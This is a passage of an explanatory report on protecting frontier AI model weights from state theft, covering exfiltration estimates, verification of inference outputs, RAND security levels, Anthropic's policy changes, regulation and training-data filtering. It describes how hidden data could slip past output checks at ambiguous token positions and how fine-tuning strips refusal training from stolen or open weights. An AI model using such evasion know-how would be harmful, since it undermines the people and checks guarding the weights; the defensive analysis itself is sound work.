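Several other assumptions in the estimate favour the thief. It assumes that the intruder has already broken in, can read the weights unencrypted, and is no more likely to be detected when more active. It also assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than worked well in the experiments. At about 28-fold, the small model's score dropped to 48.4 per cent. The estimate does favour the defender in one respect, because it leaves out insiders who could carry the weights out of the building.

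Brown and colleagues count strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Training a model so that its weights were harder to compress made only a modest difference, of 3 to 10 per cent. Their preferred measure, a hidden mark in the weights, would help trace a copy only after a theft.

### Checking what leaves the server

A company with a popular product cannot set a very low limit on outbound data, but it can check whether its model's answers contain hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this. One of the researchers works at Anthropic.

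The method relies on how language models choose their words. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, then uses a random number to pick one. If a company records the starting value of its random number generator, called the seed, it can repeat the process later and should get almost exactly the same answer. An intruder who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and those changes show up when the company repeats the calculation.

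The check has three steps:

1. The company logs every request and answer, together with the seed.
2. A separate, trusted server recalculates a random sample of the answers.
3. The security team investigates any answer that differs too much from the recalculated one.

The recalculation takes less computing time than producing the answer did, because the server can process a finished text in one pass instead of token by token. It never matches perfectly, since tiny rounding differences between runs occasionally change which token is chosen. This happened at about 2 per cent of positions in the experiments. An intruder could still hide data at these positions, because the company would have to accept either token there.

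Rinberg and colleagues tested this check on four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For Qwen3-30B, the largest, an intruder who wanted to avoid detection could use less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic to carry stolen data, and the check wrongly flagged under 1 per cent of legitimate output. This would slow a theft more than 200-fold, so stealing a 1-terabyte model from a service that sends out about a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

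This result is more solid than an ordinary detection test, because it limits what any hidden message could carry without guessing which technique the intruder will use. But it rests on strong assumptions:

- The intruder has no physical access and no side channel, such as a pattern in the timing of the answers.
- The checking server and the logs are trustworthy.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the company will check.
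- No answer leaves the data centre unless it belongs to a recorded request.

A state might well attack the checking server first, because that server also holds the weights. Rinberg and colleagues suggest isolating it from the main system and, in the strictest version, giving it no network connection. They leave open whether an intruder could find requests that produce more ambiguous positions than the ordinary conversations in their tests. They present the method as a step from SL3 to SL4 and a basis for SL5, so it is not meant to stop the strongest states by itself.

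The 200-day figure also assumes that the thief sends a full terabyte of data. A thief who could first compress the model sixteenfold could send it through the same channel in about 13 days. Checking outputs would then lengthen the theft from perhaps an hour or two to a couple of weeks. That gives a security team time to respond, but only if something else reveals the intruder, because checking outputs cannot detect a theft that stays within the permitted 0.5 per cent.

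### Would SL5 keep a state out?

In the online discussion of December 2024, the participant who argued for SL5 wanted an 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years against one of China's three highest-priority hacking operations of the year. If the risk stayed constant, the chance of theft in any month would have to be about 0.4 to 0.9 per cent. RAND's definition of SL5 doesn't specify a probability or a period.

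The two-year goal also covers only one attacker. If three states each gave top priority to stealing the same model, and their chances of success were independent, a defender with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one would have a 73 per cent chance of stopping all three.

The other participant thought that no measures could stop a state from stealing a file in use, and said that the only sure protection would be not to create the file. They added that RAND had left out many standard espionage techniques, though they did not name any. They also distrusted RAND's phrase about strictly limiting connections to a "completely isolated network", because a network with outside connections is not completely isolated. In their experience, organisations that refuse a necessary measure often adopt a weak substitute and treat it as equivalent.

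The network in the 2026 draft has no outside connections, which addresses the point about isolation. But this also means the public can't use the model, which supports the view that strong protection and wide use are hard to combine.

Brundage argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that weights are nevertheless well suited to protection. They are very large, almost nobody who uses a model needs direct access to them, and engineers can limit how fast data leaves a building. Brundage compares them with two other assets that have to be both protected and usable. States keep nuclear weapons ready for launch, yet terrorists have never stolen and used one. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely keep their private keys safe, although the keys would be worth billions to a thief and billions of people depend on them.

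The comparison with keys is more useful because it addresses the objection about files in use. A well-designed key store uses a key without releasing it, and a model can likewise answer questions without releasing its weights. But a key is tiny and the device that holds it does one simple job, so engineers can inspect the whole system. A frontier model runs on thousands of chips with complex software that changes constantly. Thiergart therefore argues that SL5 requires radically simplifying the systems that train and run models.

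There are also discouraging precedents. Brundage mentions the sabotage of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which Iran had gone to great lengths to protect. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* describes how China obtained many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property had cost over $50 billion. But aircraft plans are harder to confine than model weights, because engineers need to read them.

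RAND's experts were as divided as the two participants. At the extremes, some thought that SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The 2026 draft does not overturn RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible, because the draft depends on chips and vetting arrangements that do not exist yet.

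Nobody can currently settle this by experiment, because no company has built an SL5 system to test and no hired team could match an opponent with 1,000 experts and a billion dollars. The 80 to 90 per cent figure is therefore a goal, and the claim that no measures could reach it is a judgement from experience.

Two years of protection may also be more than any single model needs. In the earlier example, open-weight developers caught up with an unreleased model after eight months. An 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft for eight months allows a monthly risk of about 1.3 to 2.8 per cent, roughly three times what the two-year goal allows. A theft that takes 58 days would also use up a quarter of the thief's eight-month lead. But a company keeps producing new models, and an intruder who gets in after 20 months can take the latest one. Eight months of protection is therefore enough only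 if the company can find and remove intruders between models.

### The Manhattan Project as a historical test

A determined state can steal secrets from a heavily guarded programme, as the Soviet Union did from the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, passed secrets to the Soviet Union. He continued after returning to Britain in 1946, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office. Investigators caught him largely through VENONA, an American programme that decoded Soviet messages, and he confessed in January 1950.

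Theodore Hall, another physicist at Los Alamos, contacted Soviet intelligence in November 1944. His material was less detailed but helped confirm what Fuchs had supplied. The public learned of his role only in the mid-1990s, when the US government released the decoded messages.

The spying probably saved the Soviet Union significant time. The Federation of American Scientists cites estimates of about two years. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation, American officials and scientists had thought a Soviet bomb unlikely before 1953, but it came almost four years sooner. Espionage may not explain the whole difference, since the Americans may also have underestimated Soviet scientists.

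Both men already worked inside the project and volunteered their help, so guards and fences around the site did little to stop them. This supports Thiergart and colleagues' doubts about private vetting. A government at war failed to exclude such people, so a company that can't match a government's background checks will find it hard too. The long delay before the discoveries also shows how long a successful theft can stay secret.

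But the atomic spies passed on knowledge that they could carry in their heads or on a few sheets of paper. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights, and under the SL5 draft a lone employee could neither copy them nor enter the enclave unaccompanied. Someone in Fuchs's position today could more easily give away the methods for training a model than the model itself. Brundage accepts this limit and expects that protecting most research secrets would cost too much. Even if an SL5 programme kept the weights safe, a rival state might therefore still steal methods that shortened its work, roughly as the atomic spies' information did, but it would have to train its own model.

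## Can AI companies be persuaded to adopt such strict security?

A design that could stop a state protects nothing until a company adopts it. The sceptical participant in the December 2024 discussion did not expect any company to do so. The argument had three premises:

1. Security strict enough to stop a state would come close to shutting an AI company down.
2. A company that accepted it would therefore give up its leading position to one that did not.
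3. Organisations that hear what they need refuse it, adopt something weaker and treat that as equivalent.

If the first two premises are true, persuading a company achieves little, because the most capable models will soon belong to a company that nobody has persuaded. If the third is true, even a company that seems to agree may not have changed much. The participant thought that either the requirement to isolate the network or the rules for suppliers would alone be enough to make companies refuse.

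In 2024 this was a generalisation from experience elsewhere in security. There is now direct evidence about AI companies, but most of it comes from Anthropic and may not apply to companies that disclose less.

### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminals and disloyal staff but not states. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. It also quoted Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched how well the two companies protect themselves. She said neither company was fully at SL3 and that even SL3 was well below what a company needs to defend against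 a state like China.

Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a good reason to treat the rating as approximate, but reviewers without inside access can miss weaknesses as easily as strengths. The rating also fits Thiergart's 2025 estimate.

Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is better evidence, because the company had full access and no obvious reason to understate its security. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, summarises the appendix on model weights. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3, after its own scale of AI Safety Levels, which is separate from RAND's. It designed them to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several software flaws that nobody else knows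 about. Anthropic adds that no developer of frontier models, itself included, can yet stop such attackers.

The appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and hourly re-login for privileged users of cloud systems. The first two of these examples also appear in the SL5 draft, so Anthropic has adopted some of the same kinds of measure without the complete isolation that SL5 requires. Outsiders can't tell how strict the controls are, because the public version leaves out caveats on six of the ten and doesn't identify which six.

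Anthropic also expects the task to get harder, for three reasons:

- It keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, and each addition gives attackers more to attack.
- Models are improving faster than defences, which helps attackers who use them.
- Its tighter controls on distillation and on customers give thieves more reason to go after the weights.

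CNAS (2026), an American think tank, judges that US companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programmes to detect disloyal staff. But this spending may not be enough to stop a state from stealing their models.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to stop states

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, contradicted the futility argument on paper until February 2026. It required stronger protections for more capable models. If a model reached a certain capability level before the matching protections were ready, the company would pause development and release.

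Anthropic never fully defined the higher levels of protection. But in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy at Anthropic, writes that people generally took them to include protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. He also reports that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years.

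The new version replaced the promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it recommends for the whole industry. State-level security moved to the second list. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. For the latter, Anthropic's own security plan is to complete "moonshot" research projects on unusual ways to stop the best-resourced attackers.

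In November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic itself recommends that a company in that position have security close to SL4. Under its old policy, it would have had to achieve state-level protection, pause, or invoke an exception.

When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it argued that a single company might find the strictest measures impossible without collective action, and cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to stop states from stealing models within about two years except by pausing AI development, potentially for years, or by giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar.

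He also argues that a pause by one company would do little good, because competitors would carry on and the public would probably not take it as a warning. Anthropic can no longer show through testing that its models are safe, but it can't convincingly show that they are dangerous either. He expects this uncertainty to last a long time, and a company that stopped work during it would look alarmist.

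The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason to underrate its models, because it might have to stop work if it concluded that one had crossed the capability threshold. Karnofsky does not think the company made unreasonable judgments, but he describes enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that protections were on track.

A commenter on Karnofsky's post had told Anthropic employees for years that they could not secure the company against state-backed hackers. The employees replied that the company was on track and would pause if it failed. The commenter thinks the reversal was predictable and shows that Anthropic is poor at judging which safety problems it can solve. The commenter agrees with Karnofsky that the goal was unachievable, and objects mainly that the company let people rely on it.

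In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks, and that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar policies, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. But they point out that the old promise always had an exception. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second allowed it whenever a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protections.

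Williams and Freund conclude that an honest statement of limits is better than a promise nobody will keep. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it has. They also argue that it could have made more commitments on its own, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals.

The episode supports the sceptic's prediction about how companies would behave. Anthropic had publicly set a goal of stopping states from stealing its models, then gave it up as the deadline approached. This doesn't show that the goal was unreachable, because Anthropic never tried the measures Karnofsky considered too costly.

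### Would strict security shut a company down?

Karnofsky's account agrees closely with the first premise, although he and the sceptic reached it differently. Rosen also accepts that security has drawbacks. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) reports her view that companies would need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could slow the development of new models. Rosen still wants companies to adopt them, so she evidently does not think they would be fatal.

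The best evidence that AI companies would adopt such strict security is what Anthropic did in 2026. In early April its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company believed its exposure was growing faster than its protection. Its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and its staff were using so many AI agents that the usual ways of controlling access no longer worked well.

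Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Among other things, the company:

- reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data;
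- blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default;
- required internal services to verify each other's identity before communicating;
- retired old infrastructure and monitored its machines more closely.

Anthropic would not have undertaken this drive if it believed security was a waste of effort. But the drive lasted a few months, after which people went back to their jobs, whereas SL5 would change those jobs permanently. Even after the drive, Anthropic's August report still placed the strongest state attackers out of scope.

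Anthropic later accepted a delay as well. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a language model. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

This goes against the sceptic's view, since a leading company slowed down without waiting for its rivals. But the company seems to have given up little by doing so. Smaller-scale research continued, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Six weeks is also far less than the years Karnofsky thought state-proof security might take.

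The premise is most doubtful where it assumes that strict security must cover the whole company. The SL5 draft would put only the most sensitive models on the isolated network, so a company could keep selling its older models from ordinary servers. Anthropic already restricts some of its best models and has evidently stayed in business. Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, and thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a somewhat more capable model is for internal use only.

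Internal use would still suffer, because a company's own researchers rely on its newest model, often through large numbers of agents, and the tightest outbound limits would leave too little capacity for this work. The company would also earn nothing from selling a model to the public while that model stayed on the isolated network. The first premise is therefore close to true for a company that tried to put everything under SL5 within a year or two, but exaggerated for one that isolated a single unreleased model or adopted the less demanding SL4.

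### Would a less careful company take its place?

How quickly a rival could catch up depends on the company's lead and on how much security slows its work:

months until the rival catches up = lead in months ÷ fraction of speed lost

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months, which gives one value for the lead. A one-month gap illustrates the case of a close competitor.

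| Speed lost to security | Rival seven months behind | Rival one month behind |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 35 months | 5 months |
| 50 per cent | 14 months | 2 months |
| 100 per cent (a complete pause) | 7 months | 1 month |

The table assumes the rival keeps a steady pace and does not adopt the same security. On these figures, an American company could sustain a moderate slowdown for nearly three years before a typical Chinese developer caught up, but a close competitor would overtake it within months. Karnofsky believes some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, though he doesn't name them.

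It matters which of those companies takes the lead. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France. If one of them took the lead, the most capable model would belong to a company with weaker safety practices overall, though the index covers much more than the protection of weights. If OpenAI overtook Anthropic, the reported ratings suggest that the best model would be about as easy to steal as before. If a Chinese developer took the lead, the Chinese government might be able to get the best model without stealing it.

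Competition creates a further problem, because a state that wants a frontier model can steal it from whichever company is easiest to rob. Suppose two companies have equally good models, and a state has a 60 per cent chance of stealing each one, independently. It then has an 84 per cent chance of getting at least one. If one company cuts its own risk to 10 per cent, that chance falls only to 64 per cent. If both do, it falls to 19 per cent. A company that adopts strict security alone therefore bears the full cost, while the world gets only part of the benefit unless that company's model is well ahead of the others.

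Anthropic's commitments depend partly on its competitors. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and release until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' overall protection if it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models can make such a case. Neither promise covers the most likely situation, in which several companies have similarly capable models and some have weak protection.

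The second premise also leaves out the effect of theft on a company's lead. If a rival state steals the newest model, the lead over that state largely disappears, at least until the company trains a better one. A 20 per cent slowdown lasting a year reduces the lead by 2.4 months, while theft could eliminate all seven months of it. On that comparison, the slowdown preserves more of the lead on average than it loses if it lowers the chance of theft during the year by more than about 34 percentage points (2.4 ÷ 7).

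The calculation is rough, since a thief needs time and chips to use the model. It also applies only to rivals that might steal the model. Against a competitor that would never do so, strict security slows the company down without any benefit. A company worried mainly about Chinese developers therefore has a better reason to accept strict security than one worried mainly about its American competitors.

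Much of the damage from a theft would also fall on people outside the company, such as the targets of a spy agency that uses the stolen model. Companies don't have enough commercial reason to protect these people. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' spending on cybersecurity did not match what they said about the risks.

### Do companies adopt weaker substitutes?

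The third premise is that organisations choose weaker security than they need and treat the two as equivalent. The evidence from Anthropic supports the first part of this premise much better than the second.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the change excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard was designed for did not require protection against these people. It said, for example, that novices seeking help with weapons were more likely to trick a running model than to steal one, and that few employees would be capable of a theft. The reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic kept the standard's name while making it easier to meet, in the same month that it began to apply it.

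Karnofsky recalls that his colleagues understood ASL-3 differently. Some thought it would stop even skilled technical employees who had permission to use the weights, while others had a lower bar in mind. He considers the higher bar unrealistic for the time available, and believes the company probably met the lower one even without its limits on outbound data. When a standard can be read either way, people inside and outside a company may believe it is better protected than it is.

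In its policy change of February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic admitted that it could not promise to meet its higher levels. It wrote that it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Its August report was similarly open about state attackers. The company chose weaker security than it recommends for the industry, but did not claim that the two were equal.

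It is uncertain whether this will last. The blogger thezvi expects that if any leading AI company's model technically crosses one of the company's own thresholds in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way around it. He also expects companies to act when a model is plainly dangerous but has not technically crossed a threshold. He thinks it should be much harder to loosen a rule than it is now, especially while a decision that depends on the rule is pending.

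Karnofsky thinks substitutes are weak partly because people tend to follow the letter of a measure and neglect its purpose when they consider it unreasonable. He found that ambitious but achievable goals worked best. One such goal, making Anthropic's models hard to trick into helping with weapons, brought together many parts of the company. The goal of stopping states from stealing its models was so far from achievable that staff could only try long shots or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline would not arrive soon.

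Even the more achievable goal for weight security had a drawback. Karnofsky thinks outbound limits were a reasonable choice, but he worries the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, ordinary improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks. A company under pressure to meet a demanding standard can adopt a real security measure and still end up less secure in other respects.

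This makes the SL5 Task Force useful even though it does not bind AI companies to adopt SL5. It turns a distant goal into specific preparations, and the participation of the companies' own engineers shows that at least some of the people responsible for security take SL5 seriously.

### Requiring security by law

If companies avoid strict security because they fear losing to competitors, a law that binds all of them removes much of that reason. Neuberger thinks the companies should "be required to do a lot more". Existing laws already require some protection for weights, but none requires a particular level on RAND's scale.

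The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how companies can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Code calls for extensive cybersecurity measures. Under the Code, each company defines which attackers it intends to stop, but these must include insiders, as well as outsiders without state backing.

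Two American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that covers how they secure the weights of unreleased models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks.

| Rule | What a company must do | Level of security |
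|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | Not specified |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Name the attackers it aims to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and protect against them | Roughly comparable to SL3 at a minimum |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers security for unreleased weights | The company decides |
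| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | The company decides |

The comparison with SL3 is approximate, because the Code names only types of attacker, while RAND also specifies their budgets and skills. In all four cases, a company could probably comply without being able to stop a leading state. The European rules come closest to requiring more, since a regulator could decide that security is inadequate for a very capable model if it doesn't cover attacks by states. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

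California's law bears on the sceptic's third premise because it forbids false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks. A company that called a weak substitute equivalent to strict security could therefore be breaking the law. But a company could still comply if it openly excluded state attackers from the scope of its security, as Anthropic does.

Karnofsky has found that policymakers care a great deal about whether a measure would slow the industry, and that they are much more willing to require what companies already do than what nobody does. This suggests that SL3 could become a legal minimum fairly soon, but that SL5 is unlikely to become one until at least one company has shown that it works. One company may therefore have to be persuaded to adopt a measure before a law extends it to the rest.

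Regulators would also need to be able to check compliance. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that governments struggle to pay for the technical expertise needed to oversee advanced AI. They also think the EU relies heavily on industry to write and apply its own standards. A weakly supervised company could meet the letter of a strict rule with the kind of substitute the sceptic described.

A national law cannot bind every competitor either. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers models in the EU, wherever it is based, but an American law would not slow developers who operate only in China. In the earlier calculation, a typical Chinese developer needs almost three years to catch up with American companies slowed by 20 per cent. A US law that slowed development by no more than this would remove the threat from close American competitors and leave the companies a fair amount of time before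 foreign ones caught up. They would not have that time if the law effectively stopped development.

A government can also help to pay for the security it demands. Rosen argues that companies would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialised expertise. A defence ministry could also make stricter security a condition of its contracts. Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all dropped earlier bans on military uses and now seek defence partnerships. However, such a condition would protect only the models that the ministry buys.

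Some companies say they want binding rules. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a legal framework that would require developers to test their models for four kinds of serious risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. It said transparency alone is not enough for advanced AI. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also include having outside bodies judge whether each developer's safety case is good enough. But a developer that already publishes such reports loses little by asking for a law that requires them, so the proposal is only weak evidence that Anthropic would welcome a legal duty to reach SL4 or SL5.

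### Would companies admit that their defences may fail?

The sceptic also doubted that companies could be persuaded to prepare for a theft, because they would first have to admit that their defences were likely to fail.

The prediction was partly wrong on this point. Anthropic has said publicly that neither it nor anyone else in the industry can stop the most capable state attackers. Karnofsky writes that he now better understands how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers, and that other kinds of security may deserve more of the company's attention. OpenAI has not admitted this as clearly in the same reports, so this may be particular to Anthropic.

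A company that discloses a weakness gives its critics evidence they would lack if it published nothing. In response to Anthropic's complaint about the reviewers, Faisal cites the company's August report as proof that it had already conceded the point. But thezvi, who had been sceptical of the risk reports, came to admire Anthropic for disclosing failures it could have kept quiet. Praise from commentators may not matter much to a company's customers and investors, though.

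A company that admits a theft is possible also needs a plan for what to do after one, and Anthropic's July 2026 policy doesn't contain one. Its closest commitment concerns models that could help develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, recommend ways to detect and respond to them early, and share this work with policymakers. That could help against someone using a stolen copy, though Anthropic presents it as a response to the danger in general.

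Anthropic's recommendation for the industry is that a developer should be able to argue that theft of its model weights would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. As worded, a developer could meet this standard either by preventing theft or by ensuring that a stolen copy would be of little use for causing a catastrophe. But Anthropic expects the standard to require security of about SL4, so it evidently has prevention in mind.

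The first two premises of the futility argument apply less strongly to mitigation. A company can write a response plan or warn likely victims without isolating its researchers or giving up its lead, so it should be easier to persuade to take these steps. Anthropic's work on making its models hard to trick shows that it will keep working to reduce harm when the goal seems achievable. But much of that work went into filters, which do not prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

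## Can a model be built so that a stolen copy does less harm?

A company's filters and account monitoring stay on its servers when someone copies the weights. To limit what a thief can do, the company has to change the weights or make them useless on other people's hardware. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, remove dangerous knowledge from the finished model, or encrypt the weights so that only approved devices can run them.

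Most of the evidence on the first two methods comes from research on open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one has the weights, as a thief would. The experiments use models far smaller than a state would want to steal, and they mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge.

### Why ordinary safeguards fail after a theft

Unlike filters, refusal training is part of the weights, so a stolen copy includes it. But this training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them, and a small amount of further training can undo it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that users have already made thousands of open-weight models without safeguards this way.

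Developers have tried to make refusals harder to undo, with little success. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. It scored each altered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its help was. It counted a result only if the model lost no more than 10 per cent of its score on a test of general ability. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 with extra training meant to prevent this.

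### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A model that never learned dangerous information is harder to misuse than one trained to withhold it. The most thorough public test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on all the text, and others on a version without biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

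The filter had up to two steps:

1. A program searched each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on related biology. About 92 per cent of documents passed and went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents, read the rest and rejected those it rated as dangerous.

The blocklist alone filtered the main training data, removing about 8 per cent of documents. The filtered models differed in a shorter final phase of training on more specialised text. The stricter version again used only the blocklist, which removed 9 per cent of documents. The other version also used the second step to restore harmless documents, so only 5 per cent were removed. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

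O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with a public multiple-choice test of harmless facts related to biological weapons. A model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they could not compare the possible answers, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on general tests.

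The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with protections added after initial training. Even retraining on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology quickly undid the added protections, but it did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

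This is still a low barrier in absolute terms. The retraining used about 0.06 per cent as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect that finding good text on the missing subject would be harder. The harmless research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to produce, and real weapons knowledge would probably be harder to collect. Casper and colleagues think it is unclear how much this would hinder an attacker. It would presumably hinder terrorists much more than a state, which can ask its own specialists to write the missing text.

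A filtered model can still use information that someone puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that are hard for non-experts but trivial for anyone who has the summary of the right scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included that summary.

Adding a second protection called circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, made this much harder. Combining it with filtering gave the best results overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the dangerous text.

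O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper can also read it without a model's help. This is a good reply when the person needs a single fact, but it is less convincing for a long project, where much of the work is finding and combining many papers. Current models can do some of that work themselves.

A company that keeps its weights private could make use of the same weakness by putting the missing knowledge in a separate database and letting the model search it only for vetted biologists. Honest customers would then lose less from filtering, although the company would have to protect the database as well as the weights.

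**Filtering words instead of documents.** A document filter also removes a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98 per cent of hazardous documents, only 44 per cent of the documents it flags are hazardous.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data rather than whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to keep a model from learning it while it still learned biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered model did about as well as chance on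 medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, but frontier models can be over a thousand times larger than any that Rathi and Radford trained. The factor of 7,000 also describes only how little the model knows, and teaching it what it is missing could take much less work than that figure suggests. Token filtering was about ten times as robust to deliberate retraining as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

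**Confining knowledge to removable weights.** Some dangerous text will always get past a filter, and larger models may need only a little of it to learn from. Shilov and colleagues therefore let the model learn the unwanted subject but reserve a small part of the weights for it. Text labelled dangerous can change only the reserved weights. The developer switches these weights off when training on text labelled safe, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight, but in practice unlabelled dangerous text mostly changes the reserved ones. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

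Shilov and colleagues used this method to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on the English Wikipedia. They then measured how much biology text it took to bring the model's knowledge of biology back to the level of an ordinary model. They compared the method with two filters and with RMU, a 2024 method that removes knowledge after training.

| Method | Biology text needed to restore the knowledge |
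|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The reserved weights gave no more protection than the stricter filter, but they damaged the model's knowledge of related subjects less. They also slowed training by about 6 per cent. A company using this method would have to delete the reserved weights from every stored copy, since a thief would look for a complete one.

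These costs are much smaller than those of SL5, so companies should be easier to persuade. According to Rathi and Radford, most frontier developers already filter their data to some extent. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers who mentioned filtering for harmful content had published precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

A filter can also fail. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found the filtering used for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss ineffective. A developer may notice such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model.

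### Removing knowledge after training

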